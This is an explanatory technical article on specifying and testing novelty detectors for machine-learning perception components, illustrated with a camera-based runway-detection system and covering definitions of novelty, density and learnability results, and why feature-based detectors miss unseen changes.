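# Specifying and Testing Novelty Detectors for Machine-Learning Components

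## What a novelty detector does and why it is hard to specify

A novelty detector runs alongside a machine-learning component and raises an alarm when an input is novel and the component cannot process it reliably. The component is a learned model that does one job inside a larger engineered system, such as recognising traffic signs for a car. Engineers train the model on examples, but it returns an output for any input in the right format, including inputs unlike any of those examples. That output can be wrong even when the model's confidence score is high. The detector is meant to catch such inputs before the rest of the system acts on the output.

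Researchers have worked on the problem under several names, including anomaly detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the interest back to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates markedly from the rest of its sample. As they point out, this definition leaves open how to measure the deviation and how large a deviation counts as marked, so anyone designing a novelty detector still has to decide both.

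### A component that finds the runway

A machine-learning component could find the runway in images from a camera in an aircraft's nose. Airliners can already land automatically, but the present equipment is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle in an hour, so crews use it only in bad weather (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). A camera-based system could help on clear days, especially in a future cockpit with a single pilot. *LARD*, the same 2023 paper, introduced a public dataset of landing images. Most are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, and each is labelled with the pixel positions of the runway's four corners.

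Ducoffe and colleagues also wrote down the conditions of the task. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point and no more than 4 degrees to either side of the runway's centreline, with further limits on its descent angle, pitch, roll and yaw. The runway has a "piano", the standard block of stripes near its threshold. The aircraft is on the approach to one runway only, the whole runway is visible, and the weather is clear daylight. Engineers call the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD).

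In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small object-detection network to draw a box around the runway, using 6,410 of these images, which show 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways and applied a strict rule, accepting a box only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 percent of the area the two covered together. Under this rule, the network made a mistake on about one image in five.

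Now suppose the network receives three new images, each of a kind that is not in the training set. The first shows the runway through fog. The second shows a runway with a painted marking that none of the runways in the training images have. The third shows a vehicle standing on the runway. The network processes each image exactly as it processes a clear view of an ordinary runway.

Researchers call fog a covariate shift because it changes how the scene looks but not what it contains. The vehicle is a semantic shift because it changes what the scene contains. Dario and colleagues also count new attributes of a familiar object as semantic, so by their definition the odd marking is a semantic shift too. But Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, reserve "semantic shift" for familiar objects in unfamiliar forms or situations,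 and classify objects of an unknown class separately, as novelty.

### From image to alarm

Dario and colleagues built a simple detector for the runway component. It takes the camera image, before the network has processed it, and reduces it to four features: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Before deployment, the engineers compute these features for every training image, fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities with a lower and an upper limit) to each feature, and mark the extreme values, for example the outermost 1 percent. During the landing, if any feature falls in its extreme region, the detector raises an alarm and the system rejects the image.

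Most detectors have the same skeleton. They turn the features of an input *x* into a single novelty score *s(x)*, and they raise an alarm when

*s(x)* > *τ*,

where *τ* is the threshold. The four-feature detector fits this pattern if one takes as its score how extreme the most extreme of the four numbers is.

A system must respond to an alarm somehow, but Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitoring stop at the alarm itself. The usual fallbacks are to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the component, hand control to a human, or brake. However, a simpler controller is hard to design when only a learned model can interpret the camera image, a human may not have enough time to take over, and an emergency stop can itself be dangerous on a motorway. For the runway component, the natural fallback is to hand control to the pilot. An alarm 3 nautical miles out leaves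 the pilot some time to take over, but one at 0.08 nautical miles, about 150 metres from the aiming point, leaves almost none.

The score itself can come from several places:

- Input statistics measure how unusual simple properties of the raw image are, as in the four-feature detector.
- Distance in feature space measures how far the input lies from the training examples in the numbers that the network computes internally, for instance the distance to the nearest few examples.
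- Classifier confidence uses the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class, and a low value makes for a high novelty score.
- Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress nominal images (ordinary ones, of the kind the component was built for) and rebuild them; the score is the difference between an image and its rebuilt copy.

None of these methods should be trusted without testing. Reconstruction error depends on the autoencoder rebuilding ordinary images well and strange ones badly, but Salehi and colleagues note that a one-pixel shift can produce a large error even on a normal image. Classifiers are often overconfident. Input statistics, according to Ferreira and colleagues, detect sensor defects and changes in weather or light well but are weaker on new classes of object. In the runway example, fog dulls the colours and softens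 the edges of the whole picture, so the four-feature detector has a fair chance of catching it. A distant truck fills a tiny part of a 2,448 by 2,648 pixel image and would barely change the average brightness. Dario and colleagues did not test a truck; the five corruptions in their experiment (brightness, two sorts of blur, fog and random noise) all alter the whole image.

### False alarms and misses

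A false alarm is an alarm on a nominal input, such as a clear view of an ordinary runway. The false-alarm rate is the share of nominal inputs that raise an alarm. A miss is a novel input that raises no alarm, and the miss rate is the share of novel inputs that are missed.

False alarms and misses both depend on the threshold. In an invented example, three clear images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two foggy ones score 0.3 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.35 raises a false alarm on one of the three clear images and misses one of the two foggy ones. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes the false alarm but keeps the miss, while lowering it to 0.25 removes the miss but keeps the false alarm.

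To compare detectors without first choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random nominal one:

AUROC = P( *s*(novel) > *s*(nominal) ).

The five invented images make six pairs of one foggy and one clear image. The foggy image has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scored inputs at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. A deployed detector also needs a threshold, and even a good AUROC does not determine where the designer should put it.

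The fog results of Dario and colleagues show the terms at work on real measurements. They added artificial fog to the test images at three densities. Adding up the rejected images in their results, the four-feature detector raised an alarm on 40 percent of images in the lightest fog and on about 95 percent in the heaviest, which makes the miss rates 60 and 5 percent. On the same images without fog it raised an alarm 19 percent of the time. (Not all of those alarms are false, because some of the test images themselves lie outside the stated conditions.)

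The network still found the runway correctly in 71 percent of the heavy-fog images, but the detector rejected nearly all of these correct answers, which amounted to 67 percent of all the heavy-fog images. It detected fog well but was wasteful as a guard against the network's mistakes. Which of these assessments should count depends on what "novel" means, and there are competing definitions.

### Training examples as a specification

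With ordinary software, a designer settles such questions in a written requirement. For example, a programmer can implement "Warn the crew if the aircraft is more than 4 degrees to the side of the centreline", and a tester can check it with one case at 3.9 degrees and another at 4.1. Nobody knows how to write such a requirement for the patterns of pixels that make up a runway, so engineers supply thousands of labelled pictures instead.

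The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (October 2025) concludes that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee that wrote the study, which included the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich and had funding from Open Philanthropy. The study describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and covers physical systems whose failure can hurt people, such as vehicles, medical robots, and the power grid. The committee contrasts a leading image classifier's 97.0 percent accuracy with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly expect. It holds that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot achieve that error rate, so the surrounding system has to make up the difference. Among other measures, the committee says each learned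 component should have its own novelty detector.

The runway component is specified largely by its training examples, but it also has a written ODD. The two don't always agree. When Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images against the written limits on the aircraft's position and attitude, only 64 percent complied, and they discarded the rest before training. The written ODD can also change. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, 2026) tightens the limits on the approach and extends the ODD to airports with several runways.

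A specification by examples gives no guidance about the right output for inputs far from all the examples, which is where a novelty detector has to work. Between the examples, engineers assume a sort of smoothness, so an image midway between two training images should get an answer midway between theirs. The National Academies committee concedes that even this smoothness is difficult for some algorithms.

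### Why novel examples do not stay novel

Specifying the detector by examples, like the component, is difficult because it requires novel images as well as the nominal ones the engineers already have. The National Academies committee writes that "the idea of collecting novel inputs is paradoxical". Once engineers have collected novel inputs, they will usually want to train the component on them, and then the inputs are no longer novel. For example, if the runway team obtained 500 photographs of the unfamiliar marking, training on them would make the component better at its job but leave the team with no examples of that marking on which the detector should raise an alarm.

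The paradox holds for novelty within the system's operating conditions, where the novelty detector is most needed. Some examples from outside those conditions can stay novel permanently. The runway system is not supposed to operate in fog, so its engineers have no need to train the component on foggy images and can keep them for the detector. But the committee assigns the job of noticing that the system has left its operating conditions to a separate detector, whose designers can deliberately collect examples from outside those conditions. The novelty detector must handle novelty within them. For example, an airport can paint a new marking on a runway that satisfies every written condition, on a clear day, and the engineers do want the component to work there.

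Good engineering practice makes novelty detectors harder to specify. The committee wants systems in open environments to have an "outer loop", in which engineers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the component. Dietterich describes the same cycle, with revalidation at the end, in Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. Each pass through the loop makes some novel inputs nominal, so the detector's specification may need to change. Engineers can also collect data only on novelties they have encountered or imagined.

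To get around the paradox, the committee starts with dimensions of variability, which are the ways inputs can differ that designers can name and vary. Its example is other vehicles on a road, which differ in height, width, colour and speed. For the runway component, the dimensions might include the density of fog, the shape and colour of markings, and the size and position of a vehicle on the tarmac. Engineers then collect or synthesise inputs along each dimension, much as Dario and colleagues did with three densities of fog.

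Some of the resulting inputs become held-out novelties, which are known novel examples that the engineers keep out of training and use only to test the detector, together with nominal images they have also set aside. As a result, the component is not trained on examples that might have improved it.

The remaining part is a learning curve, a plot of performance against the amount of training data. For an ordinary component, designers use the curve to estimate how many examples they need to reach a target accuracy. For a novelty detector, they vary the number of known novelties used in training, measure the detector's errors on the held-out ones each time, and extend the curve to estimate an error rate. The estimate is reliable only if known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can test before deployment. The committee covers all this in no more than a few paragraphs, and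 it says engineers still lack benchmark datasets for novelty detection and tools for specifying data requirements.

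## What counts as novel

A team that sets aside novel images for testing must first decide which images are novel. Researchers use at least five definitions, and an image that is novel under one is often not novel under another. In the formulas below, *x* is an input, *f(x)* is the component's output, and *Ω(x)* is the correct output, such as the true position of the runway.

### Five definitions

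The density definition equates novel inputs with improbable ones. A probability density *p* is a function that is high where nominal inputs crowd together and low where they are sparse. An input is novel if

*p(x)* ≤ *λ*,

and designers typically pick *λ* so that about 95 percent of the nominal data has a higher density. Several modern anomaly detectors rest on this rule, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*.

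The source definition depends on what produced an input, however common or rare the input is. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that one process *P* produces the nominal data and a different process *Q* produces the novelties. In operation, inputs come from the mixture

(1 − *α*)*P* + *αQ*,

where *α* is the share of novelties, and an input is novel if it came from *Q*. If both processes can produce the same picture, that picture is sometimes novel and sometimes not.

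The class definition suits components that sort inputs into *K* known classes. An input is novel if its correct label is not among them:

*Ω(x)* ∉ {1, …, *K*}.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog photograph given to a classifier trained only to recognize cats and dogs.

The ODD definition uses the written operating conditions. If these are *c₁*, …, *cₘ*, an input is novel if

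*cᵢ(x)* is false for at least one *i*.

Some conditions concern the aircraft's position or attitude, so the image alone may not be enough to check them.

The scope definition depends on the trained model. Guérin and colleagues define the model scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, so an input falls outside it if

*f(x)* ≠ *Ω(x)*.

For the runway network, "correct" means the box it draws meets the 70 percent overlap rule. Two networks with different weights will usually have different scopes, even if engineers trained both on the same images.

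### The same four images

Suppose the network is given four images: the three from the runway example (heavy fog, an unfamiliar marking, and a vehicle on the runway) and a clear view of an ordinary runway. It draws a correct box around the runway in the fog and vehicle images, but misplaces the box in the unfamiliar-marking image and the clear view. These outcomes are invented but consistent with the network's results in the runway experiment. For the density definition, assume the designers measure density on the four image features described earlier.

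| Image | Low density | Different source | Unknown class | Outside the ODD | Outside the model scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog, correct box | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New marking, misplaced box | Probably not | Arguable | No | No | Yes |
| Vehicle on runway, correct box | Probably not | Arguable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary clear view, misplaced box | No | No | No | No | Yes |

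No two columns match. In this example, each image is novel under either the ODD definition or the scope definition but not both, so no image is novel under all five definitions.

The entries marked "arguable" depend on how broadly one describes the source, *P*. If *P* is "landings at the world's airports", a runway with a new marking is a rare product of *P*. If *P* is "landings at the 22 runways in the training set", the marking comes from a different source, but so does every runway the aircraft has not yet visited. The fog is easier to classify because Dario and colleagues added it with software, which is plainly a different process from the one that made the clear images.

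The written ODD requires the whole runway to be visible. The vehicle on the tarmac hides a little of it, so the image violates the ODD on a strict reading. The network's box is still correct, however, and nothing is wrong under the scope definition. The image should stop the landing, but a detector built to catch the runway network's mistakes would not need to raise an alarm. The system therefore needs another component to look for obstacles.

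### Low density depends on the scale

Le Lan and Dinh showed that the density definition needs a choice of scale as well as the nominal data, so it is less objective than it looks beside the other four. A different scale can reverse its answers about which inputs are novel, even if the designers know the true density exactly.

Suppose *x* is the brightness of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and bright images are more common than dark ones, with density *p(x)* = 2*x*. The least dense 5 percent of images are the darkest, those with *x* below about 0.22. Now suppose the camera's software stores *z* = *x*⁴ instead of *x*. Software routinely adjusts brightness by raising it to some power, and nothing is lost, because anyone can recover *x* from *z*. The density, however, has to change. Where the new scale pushes images closer together the density rises, and where it spreads them apart the density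 falls. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact amount:

*p(z)* = *p(x)* / |d*z*/d*x*| = 2*x* / 4*x*³ = 1 / (2*x*²).

This density is lowest for the brightest images. The table compares a dark image (*x* = 0.2) with a bright one (*x* = 0.99), with the threshold set each time to mark 5 percent of images as novel.

| Scale | Density of the dark image | Density of the bright image | Threshold *λ* | Novel image |
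|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.40 | 1.98 | 0.447 | Dark |
| *x*² | 1 | 1 | None works | Neither |
| *x*⁴ | 12.5 | 0.51 | 0.526 | Bright |

On the middle scale every image has the same density, so no threshold can separate them. Le Lan and Dinh use this flattening as their one-dimensional example and prove a similar result for images with any number of dimensions. For any strictly positive density and almost any continuous score assigned to the inputs, some invertible change of scale makes the density equal to the score. In two or more dimensions, another change of scale swaps the densities of a chosen nominal point and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

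They also built an example from an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black pixels spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white pixels do, so black and white have the same density, around 0.001. A density threshold therefore singles out only the dark grey pixels, which look almost the same as the black ones, whereas a person would choose the white pixels as the odd ones.

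An input outside the range of the data has a density of zero on every scale, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that it would count as an anomaly. But they doubt that real novelties are so cleanly separated from the data. Adding even slight random noise to a set of images gives every possible image some probability, and practical density models already spread some probability everywhere.

Their remedy is to compare two densities. An input counts as novel if *p(x)*/*q(x)* is small, where *q* is the density of some background source that stands for novelties. A change of scale divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In the brightness example, if *q(x)* = 1 on the first scale, the dark image has a ratio of 0.40/1 on that scale and 12.5/31.25 on the last, which is also 0.40. But the designers now have to guess how novelties are distributed, and the density definition becomes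 a version of the source definition.

### Why a detector needs a limited class of novelties

Perhaps a detector could avoid the guess and learn from nominal data alone to recognise novelties from any source. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, the extended version of their 2022 conference paper, worked out when this is possible. In the simplest case, with one known class, they score a detector by its risk:

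risk = (1 − *α*) × false-alarm rate + *α* × miss rate.

The training data comes only from the nominal source *P*, and the designers do not know *α*. Detection is "learnable" over a set of possible pairs (*P*, *Q*) if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk as the training data grows, at a rate guaranteed for every pair in the set.

Fang and colleagues proved that, over the set of all pairs, detection is not learnable for any family of detectors beyond a trivial one. Learnability requires a single detector to minimize the rates of false alarms and misses together. Each rate can reach zero separately, because a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and one that always raises an alarm has no misses. But when *P* and *Q* overlap, so that both can produce the same picture, no detector can minimize both rates at once. The best compromise then depends on *α*, and the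 training data contains no information about *α*.

Even when *P* and *Q* never produce the same input, detection in the general case remains unlearnable for a wide range of detector families, including those built from ordinary neural networks. These families have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings a family can produce, which normally guarantees that learning succeeds in ordinary supervised learning. The same problem arises when performance is measured by AUROC instead of risk.

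Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened this negative result by showing that detection is still not learnable when the family of detectors has no limits and the training-set size may vary from pair to pair. They explain that any finite set of nominal examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs. For instance, the images of 22 runways are equally consistent with unfamiliar markings being nominal and with their being novel. More images of the same runways would not help to decide between the two.

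The positive results all restrict the possible pairs. Fang and colleagues considered the case where the list of possible nominal sources is finite, which they regard as realistic because researchers train on a limited number of datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when the following condition holds:

for each *P*, and for any tolerance however small, the family contains one detector whose false-alarm rate and miss rate are both within that tolerance of the best achievable, for every *Q* that can accompany *P*.

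This condition becomes harder to meet as designers add kinds of novelty, because the same detector has to detect them all. It might be possible to meet a requirement to detect fog and vehicles, but not a requirement to detect anything unusual. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work universally.

Garov and Chaudhuri's most practical condition is that every novel input lies more than some fixed distance *τ* from every input that the nominal source can produce. Under this condition, their general learning procedure accepts an input if it lies within *τ* of some training example and raises an alarm otherwise. This rule never misses a novel input that meets the condition, and its false alarms gradually disappear as training examples fill in the nominal region. If that region also has a limited size, the designers can bound the number of examples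 they need.

A specification therefore has to limit the class of novelties it covers. No amount of nominal data can support the requirement "The detector shall raise an alarm on any novel image." A requirement of the right kind is "The detector shall raise an alarm on any image farther than *τ* from all training images," provided it also states how to measure distance. That choice matters as much here as it did for density, because stretching a scale also changes distances.

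The theorems rule out a guarantee over unrestricted novelties, but a particular detector may still do well on the novelties it meets. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods succeed on benchmarks partly because the benchmark data is well separated. A safety engineer can't assume that data from a runway will be well separated too. The National Academies committee names another assumption, that the training data varies in all the important directions along which novelties will arise, and nobody can check it before deployment.

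### Distance that depends on the task

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, offer a way of choosing the distance. Their framework uses a dissimilarity measure *D* that depends on the task, together with a threshold *δ*. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) puts the resulting condition in words: an observation is novel if it is sufficiently dissimilar from every past observation. As a formula, this is

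*D(x, e)* > *δ* for every past observation *e*.

Two different inputs can have a dissimilarity of zero if they differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the task. For the runway component, designers might ignore the colour of the surrounding fields but heavily weight any change in the stripes near the threshold.

The framework also separates novelty in the world from novelty in what the system observes. For example, a thin layer of clear ice could make a runway novel in a way that greatly affects the landing but doesn't show in the camera image. No detector that receives only the image can catch this, so a specification can reasonably exclude it or assign its detection to another sensor.

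Boult and colleagues measure harm separately, as regret, which is the loss from the action the system took minus the loss from the best possible action. They tried this on a simulated cart that must balance a pole. Changing the strength of gravity or the force of each push made the world measurably different from the one the controller assumed, yet over a reasonable range the controller balanced the pole just as well. So an input can be novel and harmless. Regret would identify the harmful novelties, but calculating it exactly requires knowing the true state of the world.

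### Strange inputs or wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues think that runtime monitors should target wrong predictions directly, since engineers use monitors to stop them. They argue that detecting strange inputs is a poor proxy for this goal.

Their first complaint is that nobody can say where "out of distribution" begins. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and increased the brightness in steps. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 percent. At the first step the classifier is less accurate but still gets four out of five images right, and there is no obvious reason to call those images either in or out of distribution. Human judgement doesn't settle the question, because the images that people find difficult are not necessarily the ones that confuse a network.

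Even with an agreed boundary, detecting strange inputs would not be the same as detecting wrong outputs. A network often generalises to unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor that rejects them discards correct outputs. Networks also make mistakes on inputs that resemble their training data, and a perfect OOD monitor would accept all of those inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that classifiers are rarely perfect even on the training data itself.

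Guérin and colleagues note that unknown classes are a special case. A classifier cannot be right about a class it doesn't have, so rejecting those inputs loses no correct answers. This is true of a classifier that gives each image one label, but not of the runway network, which can still place a perfect box around the runway when a vehicle is standing on it.

To see whether the difference matters in practice, they tested six monitors on two types of network, with 27 sets of OOD images covering unknown classes, changes in appearance, and deliberate attacks. They report that excellent OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD performance did not identify those best at catching errors. They also found that monitors improved when fitted only to examples the network got right. They therefore recommend judging every monitor by the errors it catches.

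The objection to model scope is that nobody can check it in advance. Dario and colleagues, whose team includes three of the same researchers, call the definition "purely theoretical" because it requires both the model's output and the correct answer for every possible input. During a landing, the system doesn't have the correct answer, *Ω(x)*. If a device could supply it for every image, the aircraft could use that device instead of the network.

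Guérin and colleagues partly answer this. Their proposal concerns evaluation, where a labelled test set makes it easy to compare the network's outputs with the correct ones. This is a strong argument for counting errors when testing a detector. It is less helpful for writing a requirement, which must describe the inputs that should raise an alarm before anyone has collected or labelled them. The scope is also specific to one trained model, so the requirement would change meaning every time the engineers retrained the component.

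*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a definition of model scope that a system could check during the landing. Under this definition, an input is in scope if the model's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its final stage relies. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction. This would catch an image that looks valid and produces a confident answer without those features. The answer could still be wrong when the features are present, and engineers have to establish which features the model relies on before they can check for them.

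Guérin and colleagues mention another compromise, in which a set of images is out of distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user has chosen. They put this aside because most monitors have to judge one image at a time. It could still help a designer who is writing a specification decide whether a whole kind of novelty, such as every image with the new marking, deserves an alarm.

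### Dividing the inputs among monitors

Dario and colleagues avoid choosing a single definition. They divide the dangerous inputs into three groups and give each group its own monitor:

| Group | Condition | What its monitor examines |
|---|---|---|
| ODD violations | *x* is outside the ODD | Position, attitude and other operating conditions |
| OOD inputs | *x* is inside the ODD but unlike the training data | The input, before the model processes it |
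| In-distribution errors | *x* is like the training data, but *f(x)* ≠ *Ω(x)* | The model's internal features or its output |

The groups do not overlap, because Dario and colleagues assume that everything in the training distribution is also inside the ODD. They justify this assumption by citing safety authorities' advice that training data should represent the ODD. Engineers may have to filter the training data to make the assumption true, as with the runway training images, a third of which were discarded.

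In this scheme, fog is an ODD violation, the new marking is an OOD input, and the misplaced box on an ordinary runway is an in-distribution error. An input counts as OOD because gaps in the training data could have left the model fragile there, even if it handles the input correctly. A monitor for in-distribution errors may also catch some inputs from the other groups, but in the runway experiment the three monitors mostly caught different mistakes.

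Distance in feature space and classifier confidence are usually called OOD detection methods, but Dario and colleagues classify them as monitors of model scope because both depend on what the model has computed. If such a score is abnormal, engineers can't tell whether the input was unusual or the model processed an ordinary one incorrectly.

Their own experiment shows how hard it is to keep the groups apart, because the available sensors determined which monitor was responsible for fog. The written ODD excludes fog, so the ODD monitor should detect it. But the dataset contains no weather information, and that monitor had access only to the aircraft's position and attitude, so the researchers used fog to test the OOD monitor instead.

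Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, make a similar division based on what went wrong. In their example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside the ODD but in a region that the data covers poorly. The model can't handle a third sign because of how the engineers tuned its training. Hodge and colleagues call all three signs out of distribution, so a reader comparing their work with that of Dario and colleagues has to check which sense of the term each paper uses.

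The National Academies committee specifies two detectors, while Dario and colleagues have three monitors. The committee's operational-domain detector corresponds to the ODD monitor, but the committee expects that it may be a learned classifier, trained on examples that "surround" the operating domain. Such a classifier may make errors and is harder to verify than a rule about the aircraft's position. The committee handles mistakes on familiar inputs through each component's uncertainty estimates instead of a detector. It wants these estimates to be accurate, so that answers given with 99 percent probability are right 99 percent of the time, and it wants the rest of the system to act more cautiously when uncertainty is high.

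The committee's novelty detector also has a narrower task than the OOD monitor, since it should ignore novel inputs that the component processes reliably. If the network finds runways with the new marking as reliably as any others, an ideal OOD monitor still rejects those images, while the committee's detector should let them pass. To test this, engineers need to label every held-out image with whether it belongs to a kind of novelty absent from the training data and whether the component's output was correct. A single correct box could be luck, so they would have to judge reliability from many images of the same marking.

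## Why detectors miss changes their training data never showed

Suppose every runway in the training images has white stripes, and an airport paints its stripes red. A pilot would notice the change immediately, but a detector that works from the network's internal features may give the red-striped image the same score as an ordinary one, in which case no threshold can separate the two.

### How the difference gets lost

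A neural network processes an image in layers. Most of the layers form an encoder, which turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the representation. Each number measures some feature of the image, and a final layer turns the list into an output. Detectors based on feature distance or classifier confidence can therefore use only the information in the representation.

Training adjusts the encoder to reduce errors on the task, so the encoder keeps features that help with it. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, points out that a classifier can need very little information, since choosing among *k* classes takes only log₂ *k* bits, rounded up, which is 1 bit for two classes and 7 bits for eighty. The National Academies committee calls deep learning systems "lazy" for this reason. Networks trained without labels have a related limit. They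 learn features that capture the variation in their training images, and nothing in their training pushes them to represent something that never varied.

A toy component with two-dimensional inputs shows how this happens. It decides whether a patch of an image contains runway stripes. Each patch has a stripe contrast *x₁*, measured from a middle level, and a redness *x₂*. The training patches without stripes have *x₁* = −2 or −1, and those with stripes have *x₁* = 1 or 2. All the paint is white, so *x₂* = 0 throughout. The component computes

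*z* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*

and reports stripes if *z* is positive. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss *L*, and for the second weight this is

∂*L*/∂*w₂* = (∂*L*/∂*z*) · *x₂* = 0

on every example. If *w₂* starts at zero, it stays there. If it starts elsewhere, weight decay, a routine technique that pulls all weights towards zero, gradually removes it. Say that training ends with *w₁* = 1.5 and *w₂* = 0. The table gives four new patches and their distances to the nearest training example, measured on the original inputs and on the representation *z*.

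| Patch | (*x₁*, *x₂*) | *z* | Distance on inputs | Distance on *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, clear stripes | (2, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, clear stripes | (2, 5) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Red, faint stripes | (0, 5) | 0 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| White, faint stripes | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The clear red stripes are far from all the training data, but they have the same representation *z* as clear white stripes, so any score computed from *z* is the same for both. If stripe contrast has the same distribution in red and white patches, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, and a threshold that allows 5 percent false alarms misses 95 percent of the red patches. Collecting more white patches would not help, because each one contributes zero to the gradient.

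The detector gives the faint red stripes a high score, but it gives faint white stripes the same score, so the colour is not the reason.

A detector that measures distance on the original inputs would catch both red patches in this example. In a real image, most differences between pixels are irrelevant, so designers use learned features. The four-feature detector from the runway experiment bypasses the network, but it could miss red stripes as well as a distant truck.

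Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced the same effect in a real network. They trained a standard image classifier on small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95 percent accurate, then showed it dogs. A network can tell cats from vehicles without any feature that separates cats from dogs, and this network's representations of the dogs almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. A detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537. A smaller network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified actual trucks.

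### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors nevertheless do better than chance on many benchmarks. In 2022 Dietterich and his colleague Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain this. They argued that detectors succeed mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent, as with the faint stripes, and seldom by detecting new ones.

Their hypothesis concerns a simple and competitive method that uses a classifier's logits. The logit of class *k* is a weighted sum of the features,

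*ℓₖ* = Σⱼ *wₖⱼ zⱼ*,

where *zⱼ* is the value of feature *j*. The novelty score is the largest logit with its sign reversed, so an image that fits no class well gets a high score. A novel object has fewer of the features that count towards any known class, which lowers all the logits.

Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. About ten features exceeded a fixed level for images of the known classes, but only about six did for images of the other four classes.

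Next, the researchers checked whether the missing activity came from the objects or from the background. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including aeroplanes, dogs and trains, and held out seven others as novelties, including buses, cats and sofas. People had outlined the object in each test photograph, so the researchers could blur the object and leave the background sharp. A feature that changed under blurring had to depend on the object. They compared each feature's contribution to the logit in novel images with its average contribution in familiar ones.

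In the image with the highest novelty score, features that normally respond to a familiar object and count in its favour lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that are normally inactive when the object is present, and count against it when active, lowered the logit by 1.1. All other object-related features together accounted for less than 0.2. Across the 857 novel images, almost all the variation in score came from the features that count in favour of familiar objects. Blurring leaves an object's outline intact, so the experiment may have missed features that respond only to shape.

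If the hypothesis is right, detectors should also raise false alarms when something hides part of a familiar object. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by blurring known objects, which they treated as an extreme case of occlusion. With sharp images of both known and novel objects, the AUROC was 0.671 (95 percent confidence interval 0.642 to 0.700). When they blurred the known objects, it fell to 0.540 (0.509 to 0.571), not far above chance. On a real runway, tyre marks that cover half the stripes could raise an alarm although nothing about the runway is new.

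A novelty detector is likely to miss a novel object when a familiar one appears in the same image. The familiar object activates all its usual features, so the largest logit stays high. An example is a vehicle of an unknown type on an otherwise ordinary runway. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, but this only works if the object detector finds the unknown vehicle.

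Novelties that resemble known classes are also hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse such novelties with known classes at high confidence. Red stripes are an extreme case because they have every familiar feature of white ones.

### The question a classifier answers

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scoring rule will fix these misses, because detectors built on a classifier don't measure whether an input came from a different source. Distance methods measure how far the input's features are from those seen in training, and confidence methods measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign.

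A classifier can be unsure about a nominal input and confident about a novel one. Many photographs in ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, show several objects, so the classifier is unsure of the label even though the photograph is nominal. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of novel classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about close-ups of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ordinary images. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers on three sets of novel images. When the threshold on the classifier's highest probability was set to allow 5 percent false alarms, the average miss rate was 66.5 percent.

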